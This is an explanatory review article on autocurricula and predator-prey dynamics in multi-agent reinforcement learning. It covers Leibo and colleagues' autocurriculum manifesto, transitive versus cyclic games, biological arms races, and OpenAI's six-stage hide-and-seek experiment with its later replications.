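# Autocurricula and predator-prey dynamics in populations of reinforcement learning agents

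## What an autocurriculum is

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another, with no designer setting the tasks. The usual illustration is a predator and its prey. When the prey learn to dodge, the predators have to find a new way to hunt, and once they do, the prey have to find a new way to escape. The term is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same world. Much of the thinking behind it comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers have studied predators and prey for much longer.

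Autocurricula are attractive because learners that keep changing the task for each other might keep improving for as long as the computer runs, whereas a program that learns a fixed task stops improving once it has mastered it. In a well-known game of hide-and-seek, simulated agents went through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy that nobody had planned. But learners might also cycle through the same strategies or stop improving.

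### Learning alone and learning in company

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program's behaviour by trial and error so that it collects more reward. At each step the program, called an agent, observes its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number, the reward, which for a simulated predator might be one point per catch. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, now usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. The predators get no points for ambushes or teamwork themselves, so if they start to lie in wait, they do so because waiting led to more points. Researchers call such behaviour "emergent", meaning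 that it arises from the interaction of the agents and is not specified in the reward.

A single agent in an unchanging world faces a fixed problem, which makes learning easier but also means that learning eventually stops. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) describe how agents in small, stationary worlds end up repeating the same actions in the same situations, so they generate no new experience to learn from.

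To a predator, the prey are part of the environment, and their policy changes because they are learning too. A pounce that used to catch nine rabbits in ten may now catch three, even though the pounce is the same. Specialists call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. They mostly treat it as a nuisance, because the usual guarantees that learning will settle on a good policy assume that the environment doesn't change. The idea of an autocurriculum is that these changes also give the predator new things to learn.

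The best-known way to exploit an autocurriculum is self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and several video games among the successes of self-play. It works well largely because a copy of the agent is always about as good as the agent itself. An agent that trained only against a far stronger opponent, like a beginner who played only a grandmaster, would lose every game and never receive a reward to learn from.

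Predators and prey have different bodies and different rewards, so one policy cannot play both sides without some workaround. Researchers usually call this case co-evolution, in which two or more populations adapt to each other at the same time, by selection or by learning, but they use the terms loosely. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), whose paper *MatrixWorld* introduces a simple grid world for pursuit games, classify self-play as one kind of competitive co-evolution and use "self-play" even for contests between unlike opponents.

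### The problem problem

The word "autocurriculum" comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). The four authors, all then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called their essay a manifesto. It proposes a hypothesis and a research programme and reports no new experiment.

Leibo and colleagues start from what they call the "problem problem": if an agent can only become as clever as its environment requires, researchers who want cleverer agents must keep building richer environments by hand, much like designing video games. They illustrate this with a solitaire version of Go, in which a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with 72 stones, which enclose the remaining 289 points. An agent that has found this solution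 has nothing left to learn from the game. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, makes the game harder on the same board because the white stones block the edge strategy. The result is Go, which people have studied for thousands of years without exhausting it.

They argue that life solved its own "problem problem" in the same way, because each species' innovations become part of the environment to which others must adapt. For example, early photosynthesizers added oxygen to the atmosphere, and many later organisms depend on it.

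They define a challenge as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. Suppose a predator makes eight catches a day by lying in wait on the left of a clearing and two by lying in wait on the right. If the prey learn to break right, the figures swap, and the predator has to learn to switch sides. If the figures instead fall to four and one because there are fewer rabbits, the predator is hungrier but has no reason to switch, since left is still better. A challenge can also be welcome. Animals that drift to an uninhabited island may find that they can now forage in a way that competitors had made useless at home. A curriculum is any sequence of challenges, and an autocurriculum is a sequence that the learners themselves generate as they adapt to one another.

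Some later work uses the term more broadly. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), for example, applies it to task sequences that an algorithm designs with help from a model that inspects video of the agents at play. This is automatic curriculum design, in which the next task comes from a teacher rather than from the other learners, as it does in the 2019 sense of the term.

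A second distinction, between choosing a strategy and carrying it out, explains why such a sequence might teach anything substantial. Choosing "paper" in rock-paper-scissors is the same as playing it, but in a world with space and time, an agent that chooses to ambush its rivals at a gap must also learn the long series of small movements needed to do so. Leibo and colleagues call this learned series an implementation policy. Each time one player changes strategy, the other has a new implementation problem to solve. They illustrate the effect with a small payoff table. While the first player keeps to strategy A, the second player's two options have equal payoffs, so shifting toward either one brings no improvement. When the first player switches to B, one option has a higher payoff, and the second player can improve by shifting toward it. A rival's change of strategy can therefore move a learner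 out of a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves even though much better, less similar policies exist.

This leads to the essay's most distinctive claim, "exploration by exploitation": an agent that always does what currently looks best will still meet new situations if its environment keeps changing. It therefore explores without trying to, whereas in the textbook view an agent faces a trade-off between exploiting the best action it knows and giving up some reward to explore others. The new situations depend on the other agents, however, and stop appearing when those agents' behavior settles down.

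### Rivals outside, conflict inside

Leibo and colleagues classify challenges by their source. An exogenous challenge comes from a rival at the same level, such as another player, species, or firm. The clearest example is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and most experiments on autocurricula roughly fit this description. But the category also includes Malthusian reinforcement learning, a method that lets successful sub-populations grow, where the pressure comes from crowding as well as from any particular opponent.

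An endogenous challenge comes from conflict within a group. Bodies have to keep their own cells from competing, and cancer results when they fail. The standard human example is a shared pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so everyone adds animals until the grass is gone, and no single herder can prevent this by holding back. The group can respond with an institution, such as a rule that punishes overgrazing. But punishing people is a burden that each herder would rather leave to somebody else, so enforcing the rule becomes a new, higher-level dilemma. If the group pays watchmen to do it, someone has to make sure the watchmen do their job. If every solution creates a new problem, cooperation can generate an autocurriculum just as competition can.

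The essay considers three proposed ways out of the regress and rejects each as a general solution. Some models assume that punishing requires a much smaller sacrifice than cooperating, which may hold for farmland, where cheating is easy to spot, but fails where monitoring is difficult. Others have many people punish together but leave out the effort of organising them. Still others tie a person's reputation in one task to their treatment in another, which gives cheats a reason to fake a reputation. These objections are reasonable but fall short of a proof, and the essay leaves open whether this "no-free-lunch" property can be formalised. Predator-prey experiments deal mainly with exogenous challenges, although a pack of hunters that has to share its catch also faces a dilemma within the group.

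### Climbing a ladder, or going round

Whether an autocurriculum produces progress depends heavily on the game. Two toy examples show why. Both use a best response, the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's current strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A learner starts with rock and in each round switches to the best response to its previous strategy. In the second game, strategies are rungs on a ladder and the payoff is the difference in height, so rung 4 beats rung 3 by 1 and rung 1 by 3. A learner that could compare all the rungs would choose the top one, which is the best response to every rung. Real learners improve in small steps, so we assume the learner here moves up one rung per round of training.

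| Round | Rock-paper-scissors | Score against previous round | Score against round 1 | Ladder | Score against previous round | Score against round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | Rung 1 | – | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | +1 | Rung 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | Rung 3 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | 0 | Rung 4 | +1 | +3 |

Both learners score +1 every time they play their own previous version, so someone who watched only the latest match could not tell them apart. But by round 4, one has climbed three rungs and the other is back where it began, having lost to its first version along the way.

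Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) generalize this in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. A game is transitive if each agent v has a rating f(v) and the payoff of v against w is f(v) − f(w). The ladder is such a game. In a cyclic game, each agent's payoff averages to zero across all opponents, so its wins are balanced by losses. They prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other. In their analysis, self-play relies on transitivity, the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor has also improved against all earlier agents. This assumption fails on the cyclic part of a game.

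Even in the transitive part of a game, where every opponent pushes the learner in the same direction, the learner needs opponents that improve with it, as self-play provides, because outcomes saturate against a fixed opponent. Under the Elo system, familiar from chess, the chance of a win is 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where d is the difference in rating and α sets the scale. If α = 1, one extra rating point against an equal raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 73 per cent. Against an opponent ten points below, the same improvement adds about 0.003 percentage points, which is far too little to learn from.

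*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examines nine games and proposes that their strategies form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards both ends. If this is right, players of middling skill are the most likely to cycle among strategies, and those who improve beyond that level encounter fewer cycles. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, draw a more pessimistic conclusion about two-player zero-sum games. They argue that as skill rises, the policies worth playing dwindle to a few that beat each other in a cycle, and agents stop having new experiences.

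### Memory as a way out

Leibo and colleagues themselves warn in their essay that nothing guarantees an autocurriculum will keep producing new challenges. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, it "endlessly chases its own tail". The implementations may differ a little in each cycle, but the underlying challenges repeat. Forgetting makes this worse, because an old strategy can return and win once a learner has lost the ability to beat it.

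The obvious remedy is to keep the old opponents. In the simplest self-play, the agent meets only its latest version. In fictitious self-play it meets all its earlier versions with equal probability, and later methods choose among them more carefully. Zhang and colleagues work through one such method, double oracle, on rock-paper-scissors. The method keeps every strategy found so far, finds the Nash equilibrium among them (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone), and then adds the best response to it. It starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is to always play paper, so it adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the method adds that mixture. No opponent can exploit this policy, though the method reached it through the same best responses that made the forgetful learner cycle. Real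 games are too large for exact equilibria, which is one reason a system built for the video game StarCraft kept a league of opponents instead.

Forgetting can be harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, rediscovered several standard opening sequences that human players know, then dropped some of them later in training for new variations. Leibo and colleagues presume that programs of this kind had found the abandoned moves inferior. An observer can therefore learn little from a strategy's disappearance without reintroducing the strategy and testing it in play.

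The essay proposes that, for humans, culture is the archive of old opponents. It argues that autocurricula should occur throughout the animal kingdom, so they cannot by themselves explain why people accumulate inventions and other apes mostly do not. People have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which would let them avoid cycles of learning and unlearning. Two feedback loops might then have increased innovation. In one, growing populations compete harder, invent more and copy good inventions, which lets them grow further. In the other, groups punish aggressive members, become more tolerant over generations, communicate better and so become better at enforcing norms. This account is a conjecture about prehistory, and the essay leaves open how anyone might set up such loops in a computer. Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding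 innovation", meaning innovation in which each advance makes the next possible.

### Arms races and the Red Queen

Biologists had the main ideas decades earlier. In 1979 Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in one lineage can change the selection pressure on another and provoke a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation, or arms race. Selection should act more strongly on a rabbit than on the fox chasing it, because the rabbit risks its life and the fox only its dinner. Dawkins and Krebs named this the life-dinner principle. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, a later study, notes that biologists still cite the principle to explain why predators so often fail. A simulation need not contain this imbalance, since its designer decides how heavily to penalize the prey for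 being caught and how often each side learns.

Dawkins and Krebs listed four ways in which an arms race can end:

- One lineage drives the other extinct.
- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own.
- Both reach a local optimum together, as flowers and bees may have done.
- The race has no stable end and cycles indefinitely.

All four have counterparts among learning agents. When the experimenter fixes the number of agents on each side, neither side can go extinct. The closest equivalent is one side winning so completely that the other never receives a useful reward.

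Leigh Van Valen proposed the still older Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, naming it after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. Under this hypothesis, each species has to keep evolving just to hold its own against enemies that are evolving too, so average relative fitness stays level however much they all change. Van Valen wanted to explain why, in the fossil record, a group's chance of extinction seems not to depend on its age. According to Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, the evidence for that pattern is disputed, but the broader idea has held up well.

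Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three forms of running in place. In the fluctuating form, parasites track whichever host type is common, which gives rare types an advantage and makes the frequencies swing back and forth. In the escalatory form, each side keeps increasing one trait, such as poison or resistance to it, until drawbacks or limits intervene. In the chase form, the victim evolves away from the exploiter across many traits and the exploiter follows, so the contest keeps changing. They also caution that predators and prey are often poor candidates for a perpetual race because of the life-dinner imbalance, and that hosts and parasites usually fit better. Prey that can hurt their attackers, such as poisonous newts, are an exception.

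One experiment they review shows that the same two opponents can either escalate or cycle, depending on how much escalation disadvantages them. Researchers let a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, evolve together with a virus that infects it. At first, resistance and infectivity both increased. Later the escalation stopped, and different types of bacterium and virus alternated, apparently because the disadvantages of resistance had accumulated. In soil, where resistance is a greater disadvantage, the types alternated from the start.

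Papers use these labels differently, so a reader who meets "Red Queen" has to check which meaning the writer intends. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review of viruses that infect bacteria, uses "Red Queen dynamics" only for the fluctuating kind and contrasts it with arms races. In machine learning, *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses both "Red Queen" and "arms race" for escalation, in simulated traffic where some cars probe others for weaknesses and the cars being probed get no reward for resisting.

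### Numbers, strategy and skill

Suppose that the prey in some simulation begin to die at half the old rate. Three quite different things could lie behind this.

Predator and prey populations can rise and fall in repeated cycles without either side learning anything. For example, half the predators may starve while the rest hunt exactly as before. Learning can also affect population sizes. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that learning by predators tends to stabilize a simulated ecosystem, while learning by prey often makes the populations oscillate and sometimes causes a collapse.

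Or the prey may have switched from fleeing left to fleeing right, and the predators have not yet adapted. Predators from an earlier stage of training, which had learned to intercept prey on the right, might catch them easily.

Or the prey may have gained skill. They turn faster without losing speed, say, which helps against nearly any predator, old or new.

The death rate alone doesn't show which it was, even if it is steady. Sun and colleagues, following Dawkins and Krebs, note that capture rates need not rise during an arms race, since both sides are improving. Predators might catch 30 per cent of their targets at both the start and end of training, yet the trained predators might catch 80 per cent if they were put back among the prey they started with.

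*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) shows how easily a change in strategy can be mistaken for a gain in skill. In its experiments, attackers and defenders learn against each other, and the defenders' survival time rises and falls. The paper calls this oscillation a hallmark of an arms race. It may be one, but a cycle of strategies would produce the same pattern, and in the paper's own example, defenders learn to spread out in response to attackers who favour flanking. The paper reports that when one side stopped adapting, the other's strategies soon stopped developing. This is good evidence that each side was driving changes in the other, but it leaves open whether those changes made them more skilled.

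There are better tests. An experimenter can rule out the effect of population sizes by holding them fixed, and can separate strategy from skill by having late agents play early ones and then unfamiliar opponents from separate training runs. Researchers would most like to establish global progress, meaning improvement against all opponents, including past and future ones, but any finite set of opponents is only a sample. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that such a sample can be misleading. If it contains only rock and paper, paper looks like a plain advance over rock, because the sample leaves out scissors, which beats paper but loses to rock.

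## Six rounds of strategy in a game of hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times. The seekers and hiders resemble predators and prey, except that a seeker only has to see a hider, not catch it. The teams developed six distinct strategies in response to each other, most of which used objects as tools.

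### The rules

The agents play in a flat arena in a physics simulator. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Some boxes are long enough to serve as walls. Fixed walls divide the arena into rooms, and the layout changes from game to game. Agents can move, turn, grab and drag nearby objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

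A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. During the preparation phase, which takes up the first 40 per cent, nobody receives any reward and the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the boxes. After that, the hiders each receive +1 at every step when all of them are out of sight and −1 at every step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose points for going too far outside the arena. They receive no reward for touching a box, moving a ramp or building anything.

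Each agent receives the positions and speeds of objects and other agents as numbers, but only for those within a 135-degree cone in front of it and not behind a wall. Sensors around its body also give it the distance to the nearest surfaces.

### How the agents learned

Baker and colleagues trained the agents through self-play, using a single neural network for all hiders and seekers, although each agent acted on its own observations and memory. When they gave the agents separate networks, the agents still went through all six stages but needed more experience.

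The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation. If a hider's critic expected 20 points and the hider went on to collect 30, then its actions were better than expected, and training makes them more likely. The difference between the result and the expectation is called the advantage, A. For each action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO then maximizes the average of

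min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" keeps r within the stated limits and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the action has become 20 per cent more likely. This keeps each update small, so a few lucky games cannot transform the policy all at once.

The critic in this experiment received the full state of the game, including the positions of players behind walls. This is legitimate because the agents use the critic only during training. A seeker outside a closed shelter sees only boxes, but its critic can detect whether the hiders are inside and whether the seeker is about to reach them. When the researchers limited the critic to what the agent could see, the agents never got past the third of the six stages.

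### The six stages

| Stage | Who changed | New strategy | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders | Close off a space with boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Move the ramps out of reach and lock them | About 110 million |
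| Box surfing | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before hiding | Later still |

Running away is a poor defence in this game because a seeker needs only a clear view. The hiders learned to build forts during the preparation phase by dragging boxes together, or against walls and into doorways, and locking them. They had to coordinate because the preparation phase is short and a gap in the wall exposes everyone. The seekers had spent millions of games learning to chase, but they could neither see through the forts nor move the locked boxes.

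Until then, a ramp had been just another obstacle. But the shelters had no roofs, so a seeker could put a ramp against one and jump in. The hiders' new strategy had changed which of the seekers' policies was worth having, which Leibo and colleagues call a challenge. The seekers still needed another 75 million episodes to learn to use the ramps. One likely reason is that they saw no benefit until they had fetched a ramp, placed it correctly and climbed it.

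The hiders learned a counter in only about 10 million episodes. They could already drag and lock objects, and now they moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before closing their shelter.

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after about 270 million more episodes, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages combined, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because a box moves with the agent that grabs it, and the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well as the ramps.

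This sequence looks more like the ladder in the earlier example than like rock-paper-scissors. The hiders added a new step each time and kept the old ones, so hiders from the last stage should also withstand seekers that only chase or only use ramps. It is less clear whether the seekers kept their earlier skills. Box surfing defeats hiders who lock only the ramps, but the rules don't guarantee that a surfing seeker still chases as well as earlier seekers did.

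### What the sequence depended on

With the standard settings, the agents took 132 million episodes, or almost 32 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence, which took 34 hours on a large distributed system. These settings included a batch size of 64,000, meaning that each update to the network used 64,000 ten-step pieces of play. Halving the batch to 32,000 made training slower but barely changed how many episodes the agents needed. According to the paper, training never converged at 16,000 or 8,000, but OpenAI's web page about the experiment says only that these runs did not reach ramp defence within the episodes allotted to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that small batches make the later stages impossible.

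When Baker and colleagues randomized less of the world, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for the cruder solution of running away while holding a box in front of them as a shield. One would expect this if a policy can memorize a good response to one particular layout. A hider that meets new rooms, team sizes and box shapes in every game benefits more from a general method for closing gaps.

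Some of the rules that mattered seem minor. In one variant, where locks belonged to individual agents instead of teams, the agents needed far more experience to progress. The minimum number of long boxes had a similar effect. Competition drove the agents' progress in every version of the game, but how far they got also depended on the designers' choices about objects and locks. Tool use also emerged when Baker and colleagues tried other games and additional objectives, so the result doesn't depend on this exact set of rules.

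### Why the score does not show new skills

The reward in hide-and-seek has the same weakness as the capture rate in an arms race. It can stay level while both teams improve, just as it would if both had stopped learning.

A later experiment with a simpler version of the game, described below, shows how misleading the score can be. The hiders' average reward was about −20 per episode when they merely ran away, and rose to about 30 when they learned to build a fort. When the seeker learned to use the ramp, the hiders' reward fell only to about 25, a small dip that gave no sign the seeker had learned to use a tool. With ramp defence, the hiders' reward rose to about 40.

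Ratings such as Elo do better, because they compare an agent with its predecessors and with other agents. But as OpenAI notes, they don't show whether an agent has acquired a new skill or improved an old one. To identify the stages, Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, both during preparation and the rest of the game. These figures changed at similar points in three separate training runs. But a ramp that a seeker drags to a shelter can move the same distance as one that a hider drags away from it. The researchers still had to watch the games to interpret the measurements, and someone would have to design new measures for every new world.

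### Competition and curiosity

Competition can teach an agent skills that its reward doesn't name. The main alternative is intrinsic motivation, in which an agent receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Baker and colleagues compared the two in their own arena.

The simplest exploration bonus depends on how often the agent has been in each state. It is typically 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so the first visit to a state earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The agent has to keep finding new states to earn more reward. The researcher chooses what counts as a state. When Baker and colleagues counted only the positions of the boxes on the floor, the agent moved the boxes a lot, more than under any other definition they tried. When they included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, the agent moved less, and the boxes moved much less.

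The reason is probably the number of possible states. If a box can be in any of 100 places, there are 100 states to visit, and the agent can only find new ones by pushing the box. Three boxes have a million combinations of positions. If the count also includes speeds, angles and the agent's own position, almost every moment is new, so the agent collects the bonus whatever it does and has no particular reason to touch a box.

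The researchers also tried random network distillation, a method designed for worlds with many variables. It trains one network to imitate the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation error is larger on unfamiliar observations than on familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus. With the full set of observations, this method did slightly better than counting.

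OpenAI concludes that competition will probably scale better than curiosity as worlds become more complex, because the curious agents interacted less meaningfully with objects as the state came to include more variables. It adds that people can interpret the competing agents' behaviour, such as building shelters, much more easily than the aimless pushing of the curious ones. Both observations are fair, but the comparison somewhat favours competition. The distance that objects move is only a proxy for meaningful behaviour, and people judged shelters to be more meaningful by watching the results. The designers of hide-and-seek also encouraged shelters by supplying long boxes, locks, ramps and a preparation phase, in a game where these things are useful. A better test would check whether agents from the two kinds of training can do anything else with what they have learned.

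### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues continued training their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and movements. They compared these agents with others first trained using count-based exploration, and with networks trained on the new tasks from scratch.

Three tasks concern memory and understanding:

- **Object counting.** The agent watches six boxes slide left or right behind a wall and has to report how many went each way. The researchers froze the agent's network here and trained only a small addition that reads the answer from its memory.
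- **Lock and return.** The agent finds a box among six rooms, locks it and goes back to where it started.
- **Sequential lock.** The agent has to lock four boxes in an order that it can only discover by trying, and needs ramps to get between the rooms.

The other two tasks involve handling objects. In construction from blueprint, the agent places boxes on marked spots, and in shelter construction, it surrounds a fixed cylinder with boxes.

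The hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher reward on lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the agents that had trained for curiosity. On shelter construction, they took a little longer than the networks that started from scratch to reach the same performance.

The last result is the most surprising, because the agents had repeatedly built shelters in hide-and-seek, yet this gave them no head start when they had to protect a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled" with the rest of the policy, so further training could not easily extract and reuse them. They conjecture that the gains on the other tasks came from useful ways of representing the scene, which are easier to transfer than skills. If so, the network had learned to use boxes to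 protect hiders from seekers, without learning a separate, general ability to build enclosures.

When agents from each of the six stages were also tested on the five tasks, those from later stages did better on the two navigation tasks, which require memory. Performance on the construction tasks was unrelated to the stage, and performance on object counting rose and fell. An autocurriculum can therefore produce several impressive strategies without improving some of the abilities that seem to underlie them. But the results do not rule out useful transfer from this kind of training in general. All five tasks came from one small world, and agents that need the same skill in many different situations might learn it in a more reusable form.

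### Flaws in the physics

Box surfing was one of several tricks the designers had not intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected solutions, recounts that the arena at first had no limits, and the hiders ran away forever. The penalty for leaving the play area stopped this. Agents also exploited small errors in how the simulator calculated collisions. Some hiders removed ramps from the arena, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

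These tricks are hard to separate from the strategies that made the experiment famous. A seeker that uses a ramp to enter a shelter and a seeker that drives a box while standing on it are both doing whatever brings more reward in the world as it was programmed. People admire the first because it would also work in reality. The difference also affects the count of stages, because two of the six resulted from an oversight in the simulator. If agents had needed to stand on the ground to push, the sequence would presumably have ended at ramp defence, as the researchers originally expected.

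Baker and colleagues describe the game's space of strategies as "inherently bounded" and think it unlikely to yield more than the six stages without changes to the environment. Once the hiders have locked everything that moves, the seekers have nothing left to use. The researchers still argue that competition in richer worlds could lead to open-ended growth in complexity, but that is an extrapolation from an experiment in which the challenges stopped getting harder after several hundred million episodes.

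### Later versions of the game

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the most convincing replication. The team included Yi Wu, who co-wrote the original paper. They used a smaller version of hide-and-seek with one room, one door, one box, one ramp, two hiders and one seeker. Agents trained with ordinary self-play went through the first four stages, from running and chasing to ramp defence, and agents trained with the team's own method did so with half as much experience. The rewards quoted above also come from this paper.

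The method starts many games partway through. To explain why this helps, the paper uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player earns a point only by winning n rounds in a row, and the game ends as soon as it fails to win one. With random play, the chance of earning the point is 1 in 3ⁿ, or about 1 in 59,000 for ten rounds, so the learner almost never finds out what the last round is worth. Starting at the last round raises the chance to 1 in 3. The learner can then practise the last two rounds, then the last three, and the experience it needs grows in proportion to n instead of exponentially.

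Hide-and-seek has no obvious list of rounds, so the program stores situations the agents have already visited and starts 70 per cent of games from one of them. It more often picks situations where the critic's estimates have recently changed a lot or where estimates from the two teams' critics conflict, since both suggest the agents still have something to learn. It mostly started the hiders inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and the seeker near the walls while it was learning to use the ramp. The opponents still create the challenges, as in any autocurriculum, and the program makes it easier to practise responding to them.

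This smaller game also has a known Nash equilibrium, which both methods reached at the ramp defence stage. It is an unusually clear example of an autocurriculum that ends, because after that neither team had anything new to learn from the other.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and reported that the agents learned to chase and to build forts. They state that their hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original. But the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, so the correct comparison is with about six billion steps. The corrected gap is much larger, but it is little evidence of the method's efficiency, because Kamal and colleagues rewarded the hiders for closing doors and windows, which the original hiders had to learn to do without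 such a reward.

Kamal and colleagues also designed a curriculum of four levels by hand. Without it, their hiders learned only to run away during 3.3 million steps of training, which is very short by OpenAI's standards. They count seekers flying through open windows as ramp use, though it involves no tool. Once the forts were closed, the seekers' reward collapsed. The study therefore supports the claim that agents can learn to block openings, but it doesn't replicate the autocurriculum. Its agents did find flaws in the physics, as the original ones had, and fast-moving seekers sometimes passed through walls.

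Researchers have used other hide-and-seek games to study different questions. In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), only the hider learns and the seeker follows a fixed script, so there is no arms race. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019), agents hide objects in simulated homes. The researchers saved the hiding agent before training, after one million episodes and after 4.5 million, then tested seekers on hiding places chosen by each version and by 16 human volunteers. This design can distinguish a better hider from one that is merely different, which the reward curve in OpenAI's game could not do.

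The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses a pretrained general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead of agents that learn from scratch. The model plays as one hider and one seeker, and the hider arranges the scene before the seeker takes its turn. The model sees the arena as images from the player's viewpoint and acts by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews what it did and adds lessons to its own notes, which it can read in the next round. The hider built shelters by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and the seeker used a ramp to cross walls by the tenth (at most 50 games). When one seeker's leap fell short, it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

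Chi and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a direct measure of efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover that objects can block a view. GPT-6 Astra's training had already covered walls and ramps, and may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, so its main task was to apply this knowledge with an unfamiliar body. Chi and colleagues report no ramp defence and nothing like box surfing. They also did not keep one side's notes fixed while the other side continued to learn, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the opponent's progress and how much from practice.

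### Attackers and defenders on a grid

*Co-Evolving Complexity*, the 2025 study with the rising and falling survival times described earlier, did try to separate these two effects. In its game, four defenders stand at one end of a ten-lane board and can only move sideways, shoot, heal themselves or use a special ability. At the other end, an attacker spends energy on units that advance down the lanes. It chooses each unit's lane, health, speed, range and other traits, and stronger units require disproportionately more energy. The attacker wins if a unit gets past the defenders or if any defender dies.

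The study trained both sides with PPO for only 500 episodes, repeated the training 100 times, and then counted four tactics. The attacker could flank by sending units down both edges of the board almost at once, or work in tandem by sending one unit directly behind another. The defenders could spread out over different lanes or focus on one lane together. The table gives the share of games in which each tactic appeared at least once.

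| Who learned | Average length of game, in steps | Flanking | Tandem | Spreading | Focusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 83 | 94.0% | 98.2% | 92.6% | 81.4% |
| Attacker only | 14 | 13.7% | 21.2% | – | – |
| Defenders only | 216 | – | – | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Neither side | 19 | 10.3% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The paper describes the two middle rows as what happens when one side stops adapting, and concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics. But the side that didn't learn in these runs acted at random from beginning to end, so the experiment shows only that an agent learns few tactics from an incompetent opponent. To show that the opponent has to keep adapting, one would train both sides for a while, freeze one of them and see whether the other stopped developing. If defenders could learn to spread out equally well from a skilled attacker that never changed, co-evolution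 would be one way to obtain a skilled opponent but would not be essential.

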